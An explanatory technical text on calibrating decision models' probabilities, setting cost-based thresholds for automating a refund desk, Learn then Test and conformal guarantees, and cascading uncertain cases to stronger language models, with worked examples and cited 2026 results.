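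For a yes/no question, the rule raises the odds to the power 1/T. A probability of 0.93 means odds of about 13.3 to 1. With T = 2, the odds fall to the square root of 13.3, or about 3.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.78, so the desk would no longer pay that refund automatically. With T = 0.5, the 0.93 would become 0.99.

Temperature scaling never changes the top answer, so accuracy stays the same. It also keeps yes/no cases in the same order, so discrimination doesn't change. Because it leaves 0.50 at 0.50, it cannot correct a general leaning towards "yes". Platt scaling can, because it adds a second number that shifts all the odds up or down. Neither method can correct a probability that a vendor has rounded to 1.00, because rounding removes the difference between 0.996 and 0.99999.

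Fitting a single temperature takes few labelled cases. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested this on the open model Laya, with cases grouped by question type and number of options. Ten labelled cases per group brought the average ECE to 0.089, and 320 brought it only to 0.078. Platt scaling did better with 40 or more cases per group and reached 0.046 with 320.

Recalibration can greatly reduce calibration error. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports that rescaling with a single temperature cut the ECE of Llama 4 Scout's stated confidence from 0.312 to 0.060 and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.233 to 0.076. Jev's fell only from 0.157 to 0.121, so it went from the best calibrated of the three to the worst. In the crash reports, however, recalibration on human labels reduced Jev's error by a factor of 3.3.

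Elsewhere, temperature scaling sometimes improved Jev's scores and sometimes made them worse:

| Source | Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JEV-as-a-Judge* | Spotting made-up answers | Log loss | 0.496 | 0.304 |
| *JEV-as-a-Judge* | JudgeBench | Log loss | 0.449 | 0.475 |
| *JEV-as-a-Judge* | RewardBench, comparing replies | Log loss | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| *OmniDecisionBench* | Questions about images (Jev 1.14) | Log loss | 0.476 | 0.445 |
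| *OmniDecisionBench* | Questions about images (Jev 1.14) | ECE | 0.026 | 0.063 |

On the image questions, the two measures moved in opposite directions. A few very confident mistakes can dominate log loss, so the temperature that minimizes it may lower the confidence of thousands of answers whose confidence was not too high.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* fitted temperatures of 4.45, 2.15 and 0.65 for the three tasks, while Sharma and colleagues' temperatures for Jev were all below 1. A temperature above 1 makes Jev less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. No single temperature set by TypeSafe could suit all these tasks. A vendor can calibrate a model only on average across its own questions, and a customer's tickets may be very different. Developers should treat the probability only as a useful score until they have compared it with their own labelled cases.

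### When the mix of cases changes

Even a careful correction can fail later, because a probability depends partly on how common each answer is. Suppose half of all tickets are refund requests, and the model is calibrated on them. The company then opens the support form to everyone, and only one ticket in ten is a refund request. If refund requests and other tickets read the same as before, the correct new odds for a ticket are

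old odds × (new overall odds of a refund request / old overall odds)

A ticket that scored 0.90 had odds of 9 to 1. The overall odds have fallen from 1 to 1/9, so the ticket's new odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, a probability of 0.50. The model still returns 0.90 because the text is the same, and half of the refunds paid at that score are now mistakes.

*PaperScorer* shows that this correction can work. Its models learned from equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, but real conferences reject most submissions. Correcting for the real acceptance rate reduced the ECE from 0.13–0.15 to 0.023–0.042.

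The formula assumes that only the proportions have changed, but often the texts change too. Brom and Weigang chose a confidence threshold for Jev intended to make 95% of accepted answers correct in English, then applied it to translations of the same kind of request. It met that target in only 8 of 51 other locales. Ordinary typing errors were also enough to make accuracy fall short of a target when the threshold had been set on clean text.

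New questions can also make calibration worse. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tested a small encoder on questions with twelve options, where its average confidence was 94.7% but its accuracy was 72.2%. The best temperature for these questions would have reduced the ECE from 0.225 to 0.046, but the encoder came with a different one. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) deleted six layers from an encoder and then recalibrated it with a single temperature. This reduced the ECE from 0.392 to 0.028 on the main test sets, but on a set with an unfamiliar format the ECE was still 0.148, about twice that of the full model.

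More labels do not help if they come from the wrong cases. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) recalibrated models that predict clicks on advertisements, using between 600,000 and 1 million recent examples each time. In one set of tests, 16 of 48 recalibrations increased the error, in the worst case from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

The refund desk could easily make this mistake, because its staff mostly read and label the tickets on which the model is unsure. A correction fitted to those tickets might be wrong for the confident answers on which the program acts alone. To check those answers, staff also need to label a random sample of the tickets the program settled by itself, and repeat this when the customers, questions or model version change.

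## When to withhold an answer

So far, the refund desk has used a threshold of 0.90 that the developer picked. A better threshold can be calculated from the cost of a mistake and the cost of having someone review the ticket. Suppose a wrongly paid refund costs the company $50, a review takes $2 of staff time, and reviewers are always right.

### The cost rule

If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, acting on the answer costs (1 − p) × $50 on average. A review costs $2 whatever p is. Acting is cheaper when

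(1 − p) × 50 < 2, which means p > 1 − 2/50 = 0.96

At 0.97, acting costs $1.50 on average, so the program should pay. At 0.93, it costs $3.50, so the ticket that the desk paid automatically in the first example should have gone to a person. The old threshold of 0.90 would be right if a mistake cost $20, as much as ten reviews.

In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a mistake. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Brom and Weigang prove that if the top probability is calibrated, no other rule based only on this probability has a lower expected cost. If reviewers also make mistakes, a review effectively costs more than $2, so the threshold falls.

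The rule depends heavily on calibration. Suppose that only 90% of the answers marked 0.96 are right. Acting on one of them then costs 0.10 × $50 = $5 on average, while a review costs $2. Over 1,000 such tickets, the desk loses $3,000 compared with reviewing them all, and the program's output doesn't show the loss.

Brom and Weigang measured this loss on 1,000 short requests in Portuguese, which the models had to sort by intention. They used the cost of one review as the unit, so checking every request would cost 1 per request. When a mistake cost as much as ten reviews, the formula's threshold of 0.90 reduced Jev's cost to 0.25 per request. An untuned multilingual version of Laya, which was overconfident, cost 0.99, so automation saved almost nothing. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.79. When a mistake cost as much as 100 reviews, Laya cost 3.04 per request before scaling and 1.28 after,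 so checking every request would have cost less in both cases.

It is usually safer to calibrate the probabilities and then calculate the threshold from the costs with the formula than to pick the threshold with the lowest cost on a set of labelled cases. Picking the threshold from labelled cases lowered the cost slightly for Jev, from 0.248 to 0.234. But when mistakes are very expensive, the choice depends on a handful of errors in the sample. For a fine-tuned Laya, with a mistake costing as much as 100 reviews, the threshold picked this way cost 0.90 per request on new cases, compared with 0.59 for the formula's threshold.

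Some mistakes are so expensive that no threshold makes it worth acting on an answer without review. Because Jev rounds to two decimals, 1.00 means at least 0.995, and a program cannot set a higher threshold. In the Portuguese test, 724 of the 728 answers marked 1.00 were right. If a mistake cost $500, acting on these answers without review would cost an average of about $2.75 each. A review costing $2 would be cheaper, so even these answers should be reviewed.

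### A threshold for each action

One model may trigger several actions in the same workflow, and each needs its own threshold. With reviews still at $2, invented costs for the support desk give these:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a help article | $1 | Always act |
| Send the ticket to a team | $10 | 0.80 |
| Pay a refund | $50 | 0.96 |
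| Close the customer's account | $400 | 0.995 |

Reviewing the choice of help article would cost more than the harm a wrong one does, so that choice isn't worth checking. A single threshold of 0.96 for the whole desk would send many harmless routing decisions to staff and still allow some accounts to be closed by mistake.

The two answers to a yes/no question can also have different costs. Suppose that overlooking a refund request costs $10, because an annoyed customer writes again. If q is the probability that the customer wants a refund, treating the ticket as an ordinary question costs 10q on average, which is less than $2 when q is below 0.20. The desk should therefore pay the refund when q is above 0.96, treat the ticket as an ordinary question when q is below 0.20, and ask a person in between. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses two thresholds like these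 to judge whether agents have completed their tasks, rejecting work with a low score, releasing work with a high score, and sending the rest to a person.

Measures that treat all errors alike lead to poor thresholds here. Brom and Weigang also picked the threshold that maximised F1, where a success was a correct answer that the program accepted. With this threshold, Jev answered 97.2% of the Portuguese requests and got 39 wrong. If one mistake counts as much as ten reviews, the mistakes and reviews together amount to about 0.42 reviews per request, compared with 0.25 under the cost rule.

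### Coverage against errors

Raising the threshold lowers both the error rate and the coverage. Suppose the desk receives 1,000 tickets and the model is calibrated. The model gives 500 tickets a probability of 0.99, 200 tickets 0.97, 150 tickets 0.90, 100 tickets 0.70 and 50 tickets 0.60. The last two columns add the cost of the mistakes to the cost of the reviews.

| Act at or above | Coverage | Mistakes | Error rate | Total cost, $50 per mistake | Total cost, $10 per mistake |
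|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0 | – | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.99 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | $1,250 | $1,050 |
| 0.97 | 70% | 11 | 1.6% | **$1,150** | $710 |
| 0.90 | 85% | 26 | 3.1% | $1,600 | **$560** |
| 0.70 | 95% | 56 | 5.9% | $2,900 | $660 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 76 | 7.6% | $3,800 | $760 |

When each mistake costs $50, the cheapest policy is to leave 30% of the tickets to people, and automating every ticket costs nearly twice as much as automating none. If each mistake costs $10 instead, the model should handle 85% of the tickets.

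Many companies limit the error rate instead, which can lead to a different choice. A 4% limit would allow the desk to act at 0.90, since only 3.1% of the tickets it then settles are wrong. But lowering the threshold from 0.97 to 0.90 adds 150 tickets, and 10% of those are wrong. Settling them saves $300 in reviews but causes $750 worth of mistakes. The overall error rate doesn't show this loss because it also includes the 700 safer tickets.

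A desk may also have too few staff to follow the cheapest policy. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses a version of the cost rule that also caps the share of cases people can review. If the desk could check only 150 tickets, it would have to act at 0.90 and accept the extra $450.

How much accuracy a model gains by withholding answers depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* ranked Jev's answers by confidence and kept the top half:

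| Task | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| 77 banking intentions | 79.7% | 96.3% |
| Topics in 205 languages and dialects | 81.5% | 98.2% |
| Sentence pairs designed to be hard (ANLI) | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Emotions in social media posts | 58.5% | 73.3% |

Jev could answer half of the banking questions with few errors, but on the emotion task, more than a quarter of even its most confident answers disagreed with the labels. A readout of Qwen3.8-27B gained about as much from selective answering, reaching 94.5% on the banking questions and 88.0% on ANLI, so the method also works with an ordinary language model. Gemma 4 E4B reached only 63.2% on the half of ANLI where it was most confident.

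### Which number to compare with the threshold

The cost rule uses the top probability, but a program can also measure confidence in other ways. It can take the gap between the top two probabilities, or their entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the options. With k options, a common entropy score is

1 + (Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln k

It is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when all options are equal. A vendor may also return a confidence value of its own. Here are the four measures for three tickets, each with three possible teams:

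| Probabilities | Top probability | Gap between the top two | Entropy score | Jev's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 0.62, 0.38, 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 0.58, 0.42, 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The gap puts the first ticket ahead because no other team comes close to its top option, but the entropy score puts it last because two other teams are still possible. The cost rule uses only the top probability, the only measure of the three that estimates how often the answer is right. The gap and the entropy score can still help a reviewer by showing that the second ticket belongs to one of two teams.

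For questions with the same number of options, Jev's confidence ranks tickets in the same order as the top probability, so a developer can use either but must convert the threshold. A top probability of 0.96 corresponds to a confidence of 0.92 with two options, 0.94 with three and about 0.958 with twenty. Using one confidence threshold for questions with different numbers of options would therefore mean requiring different accuracies. *JEV versus LLMs* checked the vendor's formula on 1,567 answers to questions with two or three options. The confidence calculated from Jev's returned probabilities was within 0.01 of the confidence Jev returned in only 86.7% of cases, apparently because Jev computes confidence before it adjusts the rounded probabilities to sum to 1. Cases very close to the threshold may therefore fall on different sides of it depending on which measure the developer uses.

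A field's name is not enough to identify the score it contains. Laya, for example, returns the top probability as "answer_confidence" and the entropy score as "confidence". With three or more options, the two scores can rank tickets differently, so neither can be converted into the other.

Measuring disagreement between repeated samples takes the most compute and gives the coarsest signal. If a model picks an option in 80% of runs, five runs will all agree on it about a third of the time. Sampling may still be the best signal available for a model that returns only text, especially if the runs contain reasoning. All of these signals can indicate high confidence when information is missing, so none of them reliably detects the gap.

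### Why a tested threshold can fail

A developer who doesn't trust the probabilities can choose the threshold from labelled cases, for example by taking the lowest one at which 95% of the answered cases were right. The error rate can still be different on other cases. In *Zuse* (2026), a report on a decision model for European languages, a threshold chosen for 5% errors on one set of cases gave 8.9% on another. In the other direction, the threshold was too strict, and the model answered 61% of cases with 2.4% errors.

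The obvious method tends to pick a threshold at which the true accuracy is close to 95%, falling slightly above or below by chance. Brom and Weigang tested this by treating 2,000 requests as the whole population, drawing samples of 1,000, and checking each chosen threshold against all 2,000. When the target was hard enough to matter, the method missed it in 39% to 53% of the samples.

Learn then Test is a statistical procedure that adds a safety margin. For a target of 95%, it works as follows:

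1. The developer fixes a list of possible thresholds in advance and collects labelled cases.
2. Starting with the highest threshold, the program counts how many cases the model would answer and how many of those answers are right.
3. It calculates how likely a result at least this good would be if the true accuracy were only 95%.
4. If this chance is 5% or less, the threshold passes, and the program tries the next lower one.
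5. The program stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. If none passed, it answers nothing.

Suppose the model answers 100 of the labelled cases at some threshold and gets 98 right. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would do at least that well 12% of the time, so the threshold fails. With 99 right, that chance falls to 3.7%, so the threshold passes.

Even with no wrong answers, a threshold needs at least 59 answered cases to pass a 95% target, and 299 to pass a 99% target. The number rises steeply as accuracy gets closer to the target. For a 95% target, a threshold at which 99% of the answers are right passes with about 100 cases, but one at which 96% are right needs over 1,300. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) likewise notes that automation rules in general are easier to certify when their error rate is well below the limit.

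The procedure needs labelled cases that are independent of one another and come from the same source as the future ones, but it doesn't need calibrated probabilities. For at least 95% of samples drawn this way, the chosen threshold really meets the target.

### Learn then Test in practice

Brom and Weigang compared the two methods on Jev. "Missed" is the share of samples in which the chosen threshold fell short of the target.

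| Target and language | Obvious method: missed | Obvious method: coverage | Learn then Test: missed | Learn then Test: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, Portuguese | 41.6% | 99.3% | 2.9% | 97.4% |
| 99%, Portuguese | 38.6% | 84.8% | 1.4% | 33.8% |
| 99%, English | 48.7% | 88.0% | 1.7% | 44.7% |

A 95% guarantee barely reduces coverage, but a 99% guarantee cuts it by half or more, partly because Learn then Test sometimes certified no threshold, so the model answered nothing. A Laya model fine-tuned on 11,274 Portuguese requests kept 85.1% coverage at the 99% target. With a target this strict, a model that better separates its errors from its correct answers is much more useful than its average accuracy suggests.

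These samples came from the same 2,000 requests that served as the population, so the test met the procedure's main assumption by design. On two sets of about 3,000 new requests, the thresholds from Learn then Test failed to meet the guarantee in two of six cases. The new requests probably differed a little from the old ones.

In some workflows, nobody is available to review decisions. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied programs that must allow or block a message, or discard or keep a document. When the answer is uncertain, these programs block the message or keep the document. They limited the share of allowed messages that were harmful and the share of discarded documents that were useful, and tested limits from 5% to 50% on 47 combinations of model and data set.

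The simplest method used the model's probabilities as given. With a limit of 15%, for example, it allowed every message with less than a 15% probability of being harmful. It exceeded the limit in 42% of the settings where it allowed any messages. Picking the best threshold on labelled cases exceeded the limit in 51.7%, though usually by a small amount. Learn then Test, which was set to fail in at most 10% of samples, exceeded it in 7.8%. This lower rate is partly due to caution, since Learn then Test certified a threshold in only 153 of 282 settings, and in only 10 of 47 at the 5% limit.

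Learn then Test can also loosen a threshold. On one moderation data set with a limit of 15%, trusting Jev's probabilities let through 68.7% of the harmless messages. Learn then Test certified a looser threshold that let through 96.8%, while 12.8% of the allowed messages were harmful. With a better model, thresholds can be certified in more settings. After Messoudi and Mansar fine-tuned the small open model Kev-0.8B for 37 minutes, the number of settings with a certified threshold rose from 13 to 31 out of 36.

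Šuppa and Kopčan used the procedure to test whether Jev could match published classifiers by skipping cases it was unsure of. Jev had fallen short of them on six of the 13 test sets scored by accuracy. They chose each threshold on a random half of a test set, scored Jev on the other half, and repeated this 50 times. On three of the six sets, which cover implied meanings, research topics and the truth of factual answers, Jev reached the published accuracy in most repetitions while answering 41% to 87% of the items. On the other three, which all involve the 737 techniques for attacking computer systems, no threshold passed.

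The comparison favours Jev, because the published classifiers had to answer every item, including the hardest. They would presumably also do better if they could skip some. But a company that already has people to handle the skipped cases may care only that the automated answers are as good as before.

Independence is the easiest assumption to violate. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* examined 32 tasks that agents had attempted eight times each. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the 256 attempts contain much less information than 256 separate tasks would. The procedure treated the attempts as independent, and the error rate at its chosen threshold exceeded the 20% limit in 17.5% of resamples instead of the intended 5%. A support desk has the same problem when one outage produces fifty nearly identical tickets. The developer could keep one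 ticket per outage, but the sample would be smaller.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. Instead of answering or withholding, the program returns a set of options that contains the right one in, for example, at least 95% of cases. The basic method has four steps:

1. For each labelled case, the program records the probability that the model gave to the right option.
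2. It finds a cut-off that slightly fewer than 5% of these probabilities fall below.
3. For a new ticket, it keeps every option whose probability is at least the cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the program acts on it. If several remain, it asks the customer or a member of staff.

The method also works with badly calibrated models, but they produce larger sets. It assumes that the new ticket is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning it could just as well have been one of them.

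The 95% is an average over all sets, and sets with one option can be wrong more often. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 tickets get a single option and 45 of those are wrong, while the right team is missing from only 5 of the other 400 sets. The right team is then in 950 of the 1,000 sets, or 95%, but the program chooses the wrong team for 7.5% of the tickets it settles. Learn then Test is better suited to a developer who cares about the automated decisions, because it measures only those. Conformal sets are more useful when a short list helps, such as when the program asks the customer to choose between two teams instead of twenty.

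Conformal prediction also needs accurate small probabilities, which rounding can erase. Jev scored zero for this reason in Šuppa and Kopčan's test on CLINC150, a collection of requests with 150 intentions. The method allowed only 1% of the sets to miss the right intention, but Jev had rounded the right intention's probability to 0.00 in 1.8% of the labelled cases. The cut-off therefore had to be 0.00, so every set included every intention.

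Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which Rafe and Das had to work out from its answers because TypeSafe's documentation doesn't state the precision. With 150 options, zeros are unavoidable, because even 0.01 for each would add up to 1.5. Tang and Zheng nevertheless mention a count of 2.4 million Jev answers without a single zero. Microsoft-Decision-1, which does not round to two decimals, narrowed 84.9% of the CLINC150 requests to one intention. It did so for few requests in two other data sets where Jev had also failed, so rounding was not the only difficulty there. Jev's cut-off on CLINC150 would have been above zero if the developer had allowed 5% of the sets of intentions to miss the right one.

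### What a guarantee cannot cover

Both guarantees apply to groups of cases. The four wrong Portuguese answers that Jev had marked 1.00 would have passed any threshold, and a customer whose ticket gets such an answer receives the wrong result however well the desk does on average. A guarantee for all tickets can also hold even if many answers in one category are wrong. To certify account closures separately at 95%, the desk would need at least 59 labelled closures that the model would have answered.

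Information missing from the state limits the accuracy of even the best possible model, and no threshold can make up for it. Brom and Weigang prove that only two changes can raise this limit. The developer can add information to the state, such as the payment history, or ask a coarser question, such as whether the ticket concerns a payment at all.

A threshold that has passed its test can also stop working when the tickets change, as Jev's English threshold did in most other languages. If the desk promises that 95% of automated answers will be right and 97% are, accuracy can fall by two percentage points before the desk breaks its promise. In Brom and Weigang's simulations of changing data, staff labelled a random 5% of the cases the model had settled alone. When the change made the model worse, choosing the threshold again for each new period kept the promise most often.

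## Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model

A staff review costs the refund desk $2, while a large language model can read the same ticket for about a cent. In a cascade, a cheap model answers every case first. The program keeps the answers whose probability reaches a threshold and sends the other cases to a stronger model, whose answer is final.

### What a cascade costs and how often it is right

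Let c₁ and c₂ be the two models' costs per case and e the share of cases the program escalates. Every case pays for the first model and only the escalated ones pay for the second:

cost per case = c₁ + e × c₂

Rafe and Das write the accuracy as

accuracy = A₁ + e × (A₂,esc − A₁,esc)

where A₁ is the first model's accuracy on all cases, and the terms in brackets are the two models' accuracies on the escalated cases only. In this invented example, the program escalates 300 of 1,000 tickets:

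| Tickets | Number | First model right | Stronger model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 700 | 680 | 675 |
| Escalated | 300 | 170 | 240 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 915 |

The cascade gets 680 + 240 = 920 of the 1,000 tickets right. The formula gives the same accuracy: 0.85 + 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.567) = 0.92. At the prices in *System1-Arena*, running Jev first and Claude Opus 5.5 second costs $0.05 + 0.3 × $10.38 = $3.16 for these tickets, compared with $10.38 for Opus alone.

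This cascade beats the first model because the stronger model does better on the escalated tickets, but it beats the stronger model only because the first model happens to do better on the tickets it keeps. If the first model had got 670 of those right, the cascade would have scored 910, below the stronger model's 915.

The stronger model gets only 80% of the escalated tickets right, compared with 91.5% of all tickets, because the escalated tickets are the hard ones. Using the 91.5% figure for them would overstate the cascade's accuracy as 95.5%. Hard tickets are also often longer. If the escalated tickets cost twice the average to run on Opus, the cascade costs $6.28, which is 60% of the price of Opus alone instead of 30%.

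A cascade is cheaper than the stronger model alone if the first model decides more than c₁/c₂ of the cases without passing them on, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs per case of the first and the stronger model. For Jev and Opus this threshold is about 0.5%, so almost any cascade of the two saves money. If the stronger model is a language model that costs only five times as much as the first model, the threshold rises to 20%.

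This test can mislead when there are three models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an example with costs of 1, 2 and 100 per case. The first model answers only 10% of the cases without passing them on, below the 50% it would need to pay for itself against the second. But removing it raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22, because the second model has low confidence on those cases and passes them to the third.

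Once the program has paid for the first model's answer, it should escalate if the expected reduction in mistakes is worth more than the second call costs. When a wrong refund costs $50 and a call to Opus costs a cent, escalating is worthwhile even if Opus is only 0.02 percentage points more likely to be right. The cascade in the example saves about $7 in fees per 1,000 tickets, and a single extra wrong refund would cost more than that. Saving on fees makes more sense for large numbers of decisions where mistakes cost little, such as choosing help articles.

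### When both models make the same mistakes

Escalation cannot help if the stronger model gets the same cases wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this on 5,003 human-labelled judgements of whether, or how well, a piece of work met a criterion, such as the grammar of a learner's essay. It compared Jev and Perplexity's pplx-decider with three cheaper language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The language models reasoned before they answered, so one might expect them to make errors on different cases.

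The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) on its 84 most confident errors on graded scales. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. For pplx-decider's most confident errors, the share was 86.5%. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors, so no threshold for passing cases to a stronger model could have corrected many of them.

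Cascades built from the recorded verdicts therefore saved money but added little accuracy. With Jev as the first judge and thresholds chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, the largest gain over the best single judge was 1.5 points, and on six of the nine sets of judgements the cascade was less accurate than that judge. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade that matched the accuracy of the best language model cost less than half as much.

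Some of the shared errors may not be real errors. For 72 of Jev's 84 errors, several people had rated the work, and in 62 of those cases the raters disagreed with one another. They may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case a stronger model has no way to find the expected answer.

The more expensive model can also be less accurate. On the learners' essays, pplx-decider was right 47.1% of the time, while Gemini, the best of the three language models, was right 29.8% of the time. Gemini corrected only 9.4% of pplx-decider's errors on these essays.

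### Keeping Jev's confident verdicts

The models share far fewer errors when a judge can work out the answer. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev 1.13 got 75 of 350 pairs wrong on JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the correct one of two answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics, logic and programming. GPT-6 Astra got 60 of those 75 right. The researchers combined the two models as follows:

1. Jev compares the two answers twice, once in each order, and the program averages the probabilities.
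2. If the higher probability is at least 0.90, Jev's verdict is final.
3. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing Jev's verdict.

They chose the threshold using 96 labelled pairs and fixed it before the main test on 1,610 others. They then ran the cascade live on two new sets of questions with objectively correct answers. For each set, they used a more cautious rule to choose a threshold from 100 labelled pairs.

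| Test | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Both together | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| New questions, 570 pairs | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

In the main test, the cascade escalated 31.5% of pairs, and these contained 85% of Jev's errors. The cascade scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-6, but this lead comes entirely from RewardBench and may partly reflect wrong labels. When a member of the team judged 29 disputed RewardBench pairs without seeing the labels, they sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with Jev on 5. The safer conclusion is that the cascade was about as accurate as GPT-6 for less than half the price.

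On the new questions, the cautious rule set the thresholds at 0.95 and 0.99, so Jev answered only a quarter of the pairs. The cascade lost no accuracy, but it saved only a quarter of the fee and almost no time, with a median of 1.87 seconds against 1.91 for GPT-6 alone. In an earlier live run on the old benchmarks, the median was 0.27 seconds for the cascade and 2.10 for GPT-6 alone. The cascade's median was that low because Jev answered just over half of the pairs without GPT-6. The slowest pairs took about as long as with GPT-6 alone, since an escalated pair goes through both models.

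A cheap language model can also go first, but the ones the researchers tried worked less well. Under the same rule, GPT-4.1 mini kept 8.1% of the JudgeBench pairs, and its cascade cost 98% as much as GPT-6. Gemini 3 Flash kept 79.6%, but its cascade was 4.4 points less accurate than GPT-6. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, and none of the cheap models was among the newest.

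Jev's confidence is less reliable when the wrong answer is written more elaborately than the right one. On such pairs, the cascade would have scored a point below GPT-6 with a threshold of 0.90. When Jev checked general replies for made-up content without any reference text, its confidence did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.498), so no threshold would help.

Newer models show a similar difference between tasks. Subramanian ran Jev 1.14 and pplx-decider 1.2 first and escalated uncertain items to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can recognise which reply follows an instruction, escalating 17% of items matched Opus's score of 91.7%. On JudgeBench, escalating 60% gave a score of 92.3%, below Opus's 94.4%.

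### Reasoning only about doubtful cases

The stronger model can be the same model with time to reason. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen and colleagues tuned three language models to answer by readout and added a router that sends uncertain questions to the untuned version of the same model, which reasons once before answering. The router escalates a question when the margin between the scores of the top two options falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set this threshold to escalate the 30% of validation questions with the smallest margins, and then left it unchanged.

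On the development sets, the router recovered a median of 92% of the accuracy that reasoning adds, while generating 27% to 58% of the tokens. For example, if a readout scored 80% and reasoning 90%, recovering 92% of the difference would mean scoring 89.2%. Choosing the same number of questions at random recovered only 20% to 35%, so the margin helps identify the questions on which reasoning helps. Results for individual models and sets ranged from 66% to 140%. A figure above 100% means the router scored higher than reasoning about every question, which is possible because the readout gets some questions right that reasoning gets wrong.

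The results were less favourable on the final test sets. On human-labelled questions, the router used 52% to 80% of the tokens because more margins fell below the threshold. On questions with newly invented rules, it scored 15 to 18 points above the readout but 2 to 7 points below full reasoning. Token counts also overstate the saving, since the model processes the prompt of each escalated question twice.

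Escalation can make answers worse. On the benchmark of 13 human-labelled tasks where reasoning had lowered Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy, the tuned readout scored 75.7%, reasoning 72.8% and the router 74.0%. Developers should therefore check on labelled cases that the second answer is better before adding escalation.

### Why gates save less than expected

A gate uses few resources to decide whether to run a step that uses many, such as a safety review or a call to a language model. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, Li (2026) tested Jev 1.13 and the open model Laya at 11 decision points in agent workflows. Both models received the same 7,283 cases, built from 18 public sources, and the same 6,640 variants, which had changes such as a different option order.

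Jev was more accurate than Laya at nine of the 11 points, by 11 to 46 percentage points. With 50 tools to choose from, Jev picked the right one at least 98.8% of the time. Laya did so 53.8% of the time, largely because its software cuts each of the 50 tool descriptions to about four tokens. The next table shows how the two models did on five yes/no questions.

| Question | Jev: "yes" cases missed | Jev: "no" cases answered "yes" | Laya: "yes" cases missed | Laya: "no" cases answered "yes" |
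|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the request need a tool? | 2.7% | 40.0% | 6.7% | 74.7% |
| Does the text try to give the AI instructions? | 7.0% | 7.0% | 22.0% | 21.5% |
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 4.0% | 16.0% | 5.0% | 37.0% |
| Is the request harmful? | 25.5% | 32.0% | 81.5% | 8.5% |
| Does the text contain personal data? | 15.0% | 66.0% | 77.0% | 39.0% |

The models tied at the other two points. Both were about 61% accurate at judging whether a retrieved passage was relevant, and neither could predict whether a request needed an expensive language model or a cheap one. Jev chose the cheap one for 99.5% of the requests, although half of them needed the expensive one. The labels for this task are noisy, because a weak model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A cascade doesn't have to predict which model a request needs, because its first model tries the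 question before the program decides whether to escalate.

To find out what a gate saves, Li put Jev in front of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model that reviews requests for harmful content. A request skipped the review if Jev estimated its probability of being harmful as below a threshold.

| Threshold | Requests reviewed | Harmful requests missed | Cost relative to reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
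| No gate | 100% | 11.6% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 75.2% | 11.6% | 104.7% |
| 0.10 | 65.6% | 11.6% | 95.7% |
| 0.20 | 58.9% | 12.0% | 87.8% |
| 0.30 | 53.3% | 15.1% | 80.9% |

At a threshold of 0.10, the reviewer handles 34.4% fewer requests, but its bill falls by only 23.9%, apparently because the requests it still receives cost more than average. Jev also has to process every request, at about a fifth of the cost of a review, which reduces the net saving to 4.3%. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6 Astra cost 277 times as much as Jev, so Jev's fee hardly mattered. When the reviewer is cheap, the main benefit of putting Jev in front of it is speed, because about a third of the requests get through in 0.3 seconds instead of waiting several seconds for a review.

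The mix of cases also limits how many language model calls a program can avoid. A gate can skip the call when the retrieved text is irrelevant, but even a perfect gate must allow it when the text is relevant. In Li's data, a perfect gate would have avoided 58% of the calls. When allowed to lose 5% of the answerable questions, Jev avoided 20% of the calls and Laya 8%. Li suggests that the program search again when a text is doubtful, rather than skip the answer.

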